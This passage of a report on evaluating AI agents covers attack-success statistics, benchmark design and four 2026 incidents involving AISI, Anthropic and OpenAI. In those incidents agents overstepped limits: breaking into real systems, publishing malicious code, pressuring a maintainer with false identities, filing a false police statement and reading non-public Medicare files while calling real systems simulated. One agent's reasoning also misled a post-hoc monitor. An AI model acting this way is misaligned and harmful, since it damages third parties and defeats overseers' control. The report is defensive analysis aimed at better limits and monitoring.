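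Fixed texts also understate what a persistent attacker can do. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attacker makes *k* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If 7% of single attempts succeed, ten attempts have about a 52% chance of at least one success. Real attackers also change their wording after a failure, as the automatically refined attacks on SOPBench did.

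A low starting rate also makes defences hard to compare. A researcher would need roughly 630 independent attempts with a defence, and as many without it, to detect reliably that it had halved a 7% rate. Even zero successful attacks may mean little, because twelve independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time if the true success rate were 22%.

Newer tests deal with some of these problems. MicroNet carries out the attacker's actions itself, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's competence. SOPBench includes leaks that happen without an attacker, and most ReplanInject tasks draw part of the plan from hostile text. Other researchers test agents on live websites, which adds real layouts and login procedures. But a live test has to intercept the last request to avoid placing a real order, so it can't show how the site would have responded.

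### Whether ordinary work still gets done

An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a useful test also runs ordinary tasks with and without the limits and counts how many the agent finishes. This comparison is less informative when the agent finishes few tasks even without the limits. On some of the benchmarks used to test SOPGuard, the unprotected agent already failed most tasks, so a defence could not reduce the number finished by much.

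The scoring also has to separate permitted tasks from forbidden ones, or a correct refusal will count as a failure. For this reason, the share of permitted work completed safely that Millstone and colleagues report is more informative than their overall completion rate.

Testers should count approvals along with completed tasks. A system that finishes every task by asking the user twenty questions may do well in a test with an ideal user but badly with a tired one.

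### Logs of effects as well as refusals

Once an agent is in use, a log of refusals is the easiest evidence to collect, but it lists only the requests that a limit blocked. A permitted request with a harmful effect looks like a success. To find such requests, someone has to compare the target system's records, such as comments posted or messages sent, with what the grant allowed. This works best if the agent has its own identity.

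A change in the target system that no grant allows means that a limit failed to block it. If the agent reported a change that the target system doesn't show, the agent probably wrongly assumed that its action had succeeded.

Refusals can still give early warning, because an agent may try another way to reach the same goal after a refusal. In the Medicare case below, the agent moved on to a different government site.

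The four cases below all became public in the second half of 2026. They prove that such failures can happen but can't establish how often, because nobody knows how many similar actions went unnoticed, and the organisations involved chose unusual conditions for many of their tests.

### The UK AI Security Institute's exercise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what attackers could do with advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents ran in virtual machines isolated from its other systems. AISI gave them open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

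The agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding protected data. AISI didn't tell them to leave outside systems alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope.

In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

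The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner.

AISI is now giving these exercises the detailed network controls its other evaluations already had, along with monitoring that can block an action in real time. Staff must justify internet access instead of granting it by default. They will also check that each task can be solved within its scope.

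The sandbox held throughout. The failure was that the agents had permissions far broader than the task required, with no limit on what they could do through their internet connection. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which the agent defeats a control. A test that looked only for escapes from the virtual machine would have passed all 122 runs.

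Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. These figures don't apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on and prompts rarely make a task look impossible. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

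### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's own incidents began with a network limit that existed only in the prompt. In evaluations built by an outside partner, Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off, as is standard in such tests, and no prompt specified which systems were in scope.

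Four models broke into real systems in a total of seven runs, as Anthropic (2026) reported in its September assessment:

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
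| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

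Anthropic stopped the evaluations on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and disclosed three incidents a week later. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, while staff were collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

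Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes transcript reviews and monitoring that blocks escape attempts and unexpected internet access in real time. Outside partners must now meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also added tests of whether models stay within their limits, including a challenge that has no solution within the permitted scope.

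Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Sending one request to an outside address before each evaluation would have been an easy way to find out that they weren't.

The company doesn't blame the faulty network alone, though. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept calling the internet a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. The research model continued the attack in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

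A written limit might have helped, since hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. But in a simulated challenge that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic warns that these results are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

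Anthropic also replayed the three main incidents through its monitors. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it judged from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. This supports hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as auto mode does. Three incidents are too few to estimate a miss rate, and Anthropic built the live monitors after learning from the incidents what to look for.

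### Unintended actions on live websites

An agent can overstep on a real site even outside a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers cases in which Claude could reach live websites, including some that belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

Anthropic gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the sites involved. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) describes one case. During a test built around a routine task, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false witness statement about an unsolved murder.

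Anthropic sorts the actions into four groups, and a different kind of limit failed in each:

- Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. Nothing between the model and the site stopped the submission, so the limit was the model's own judgement.
- It got round limits in its tool for fetching web pages, which is a failure of a request rule.
- It reached data that a site had reserved for people with a token or a paid account. There the site's own access control failed.
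- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, another failure at the target system.

The false statement went unnoticed for two months, according to Loupia. Anthropic has since notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Because this limit is on the network route, it works even when the model misjudges a form. It doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday use of Claude, where some of the cases arose. An agent in an evaluation also now has good reason to believe that nothing it does is real, so its behaviour there is a weaker guide to what it would do on a live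 site.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and could reach live government sites.

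Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or passwords.

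OpenAI found the breach by reviewing the records of billions of training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It told Services Australia 29 days later, in an email to an inbox for public tip-offs. The agency's security team saw the email about 36 hours after that and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). It named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids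 full public glare*).

Two limits failed here. The portal's access control let a stranger's instructions run on the server, and nothing on OpenAI's side confined a research task to published data. OpenAI also missed a warning when the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the first site. If OpenAI had paused the agent then, someone could have stepped in before the agent reached the Medicare portal.

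### Request limits and bans on changes in these cases

AISI's exercise shows how limits on requests would differ from bans on changing outside state, although its report doesn't compare the two. The agents needed the internet mainly to download tools. A rule that allowed only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS would have permitted most downloads but blocked the POST requests that sites normally require to open an account, propose a code change or send a message. It could have stopped much of what happened even if nobody had predicted that an agent would invent false identities. It would still have had the usual gaps, such as data sent out in a URL and traffic that bypasses the check.

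A ban on changing anything outside the simulated network would have covered nearly all the same actions and made clear to the agents that those actions were out of bounds. But Mythos 5's results in the simulated challenge suggest that it might not have obeyed the ban.

The choice between a ban on changes and a request rule matters more for the website cases. A ban on changes clearly forbids sending a statement to the police, however the form submits it, while a request rule forbids it only if the form uses POST. But neither rule protects data behind a token or a fee, because reading it changes nothing and may take only a GET request. Neither rule covers most of the Medicare breach, either. Creating the test file broke a ban on changes, but reading the internal files did not. To forbid reading them, OpenAI would have had to limit what the agent could read, for example to the portal's public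 pages.
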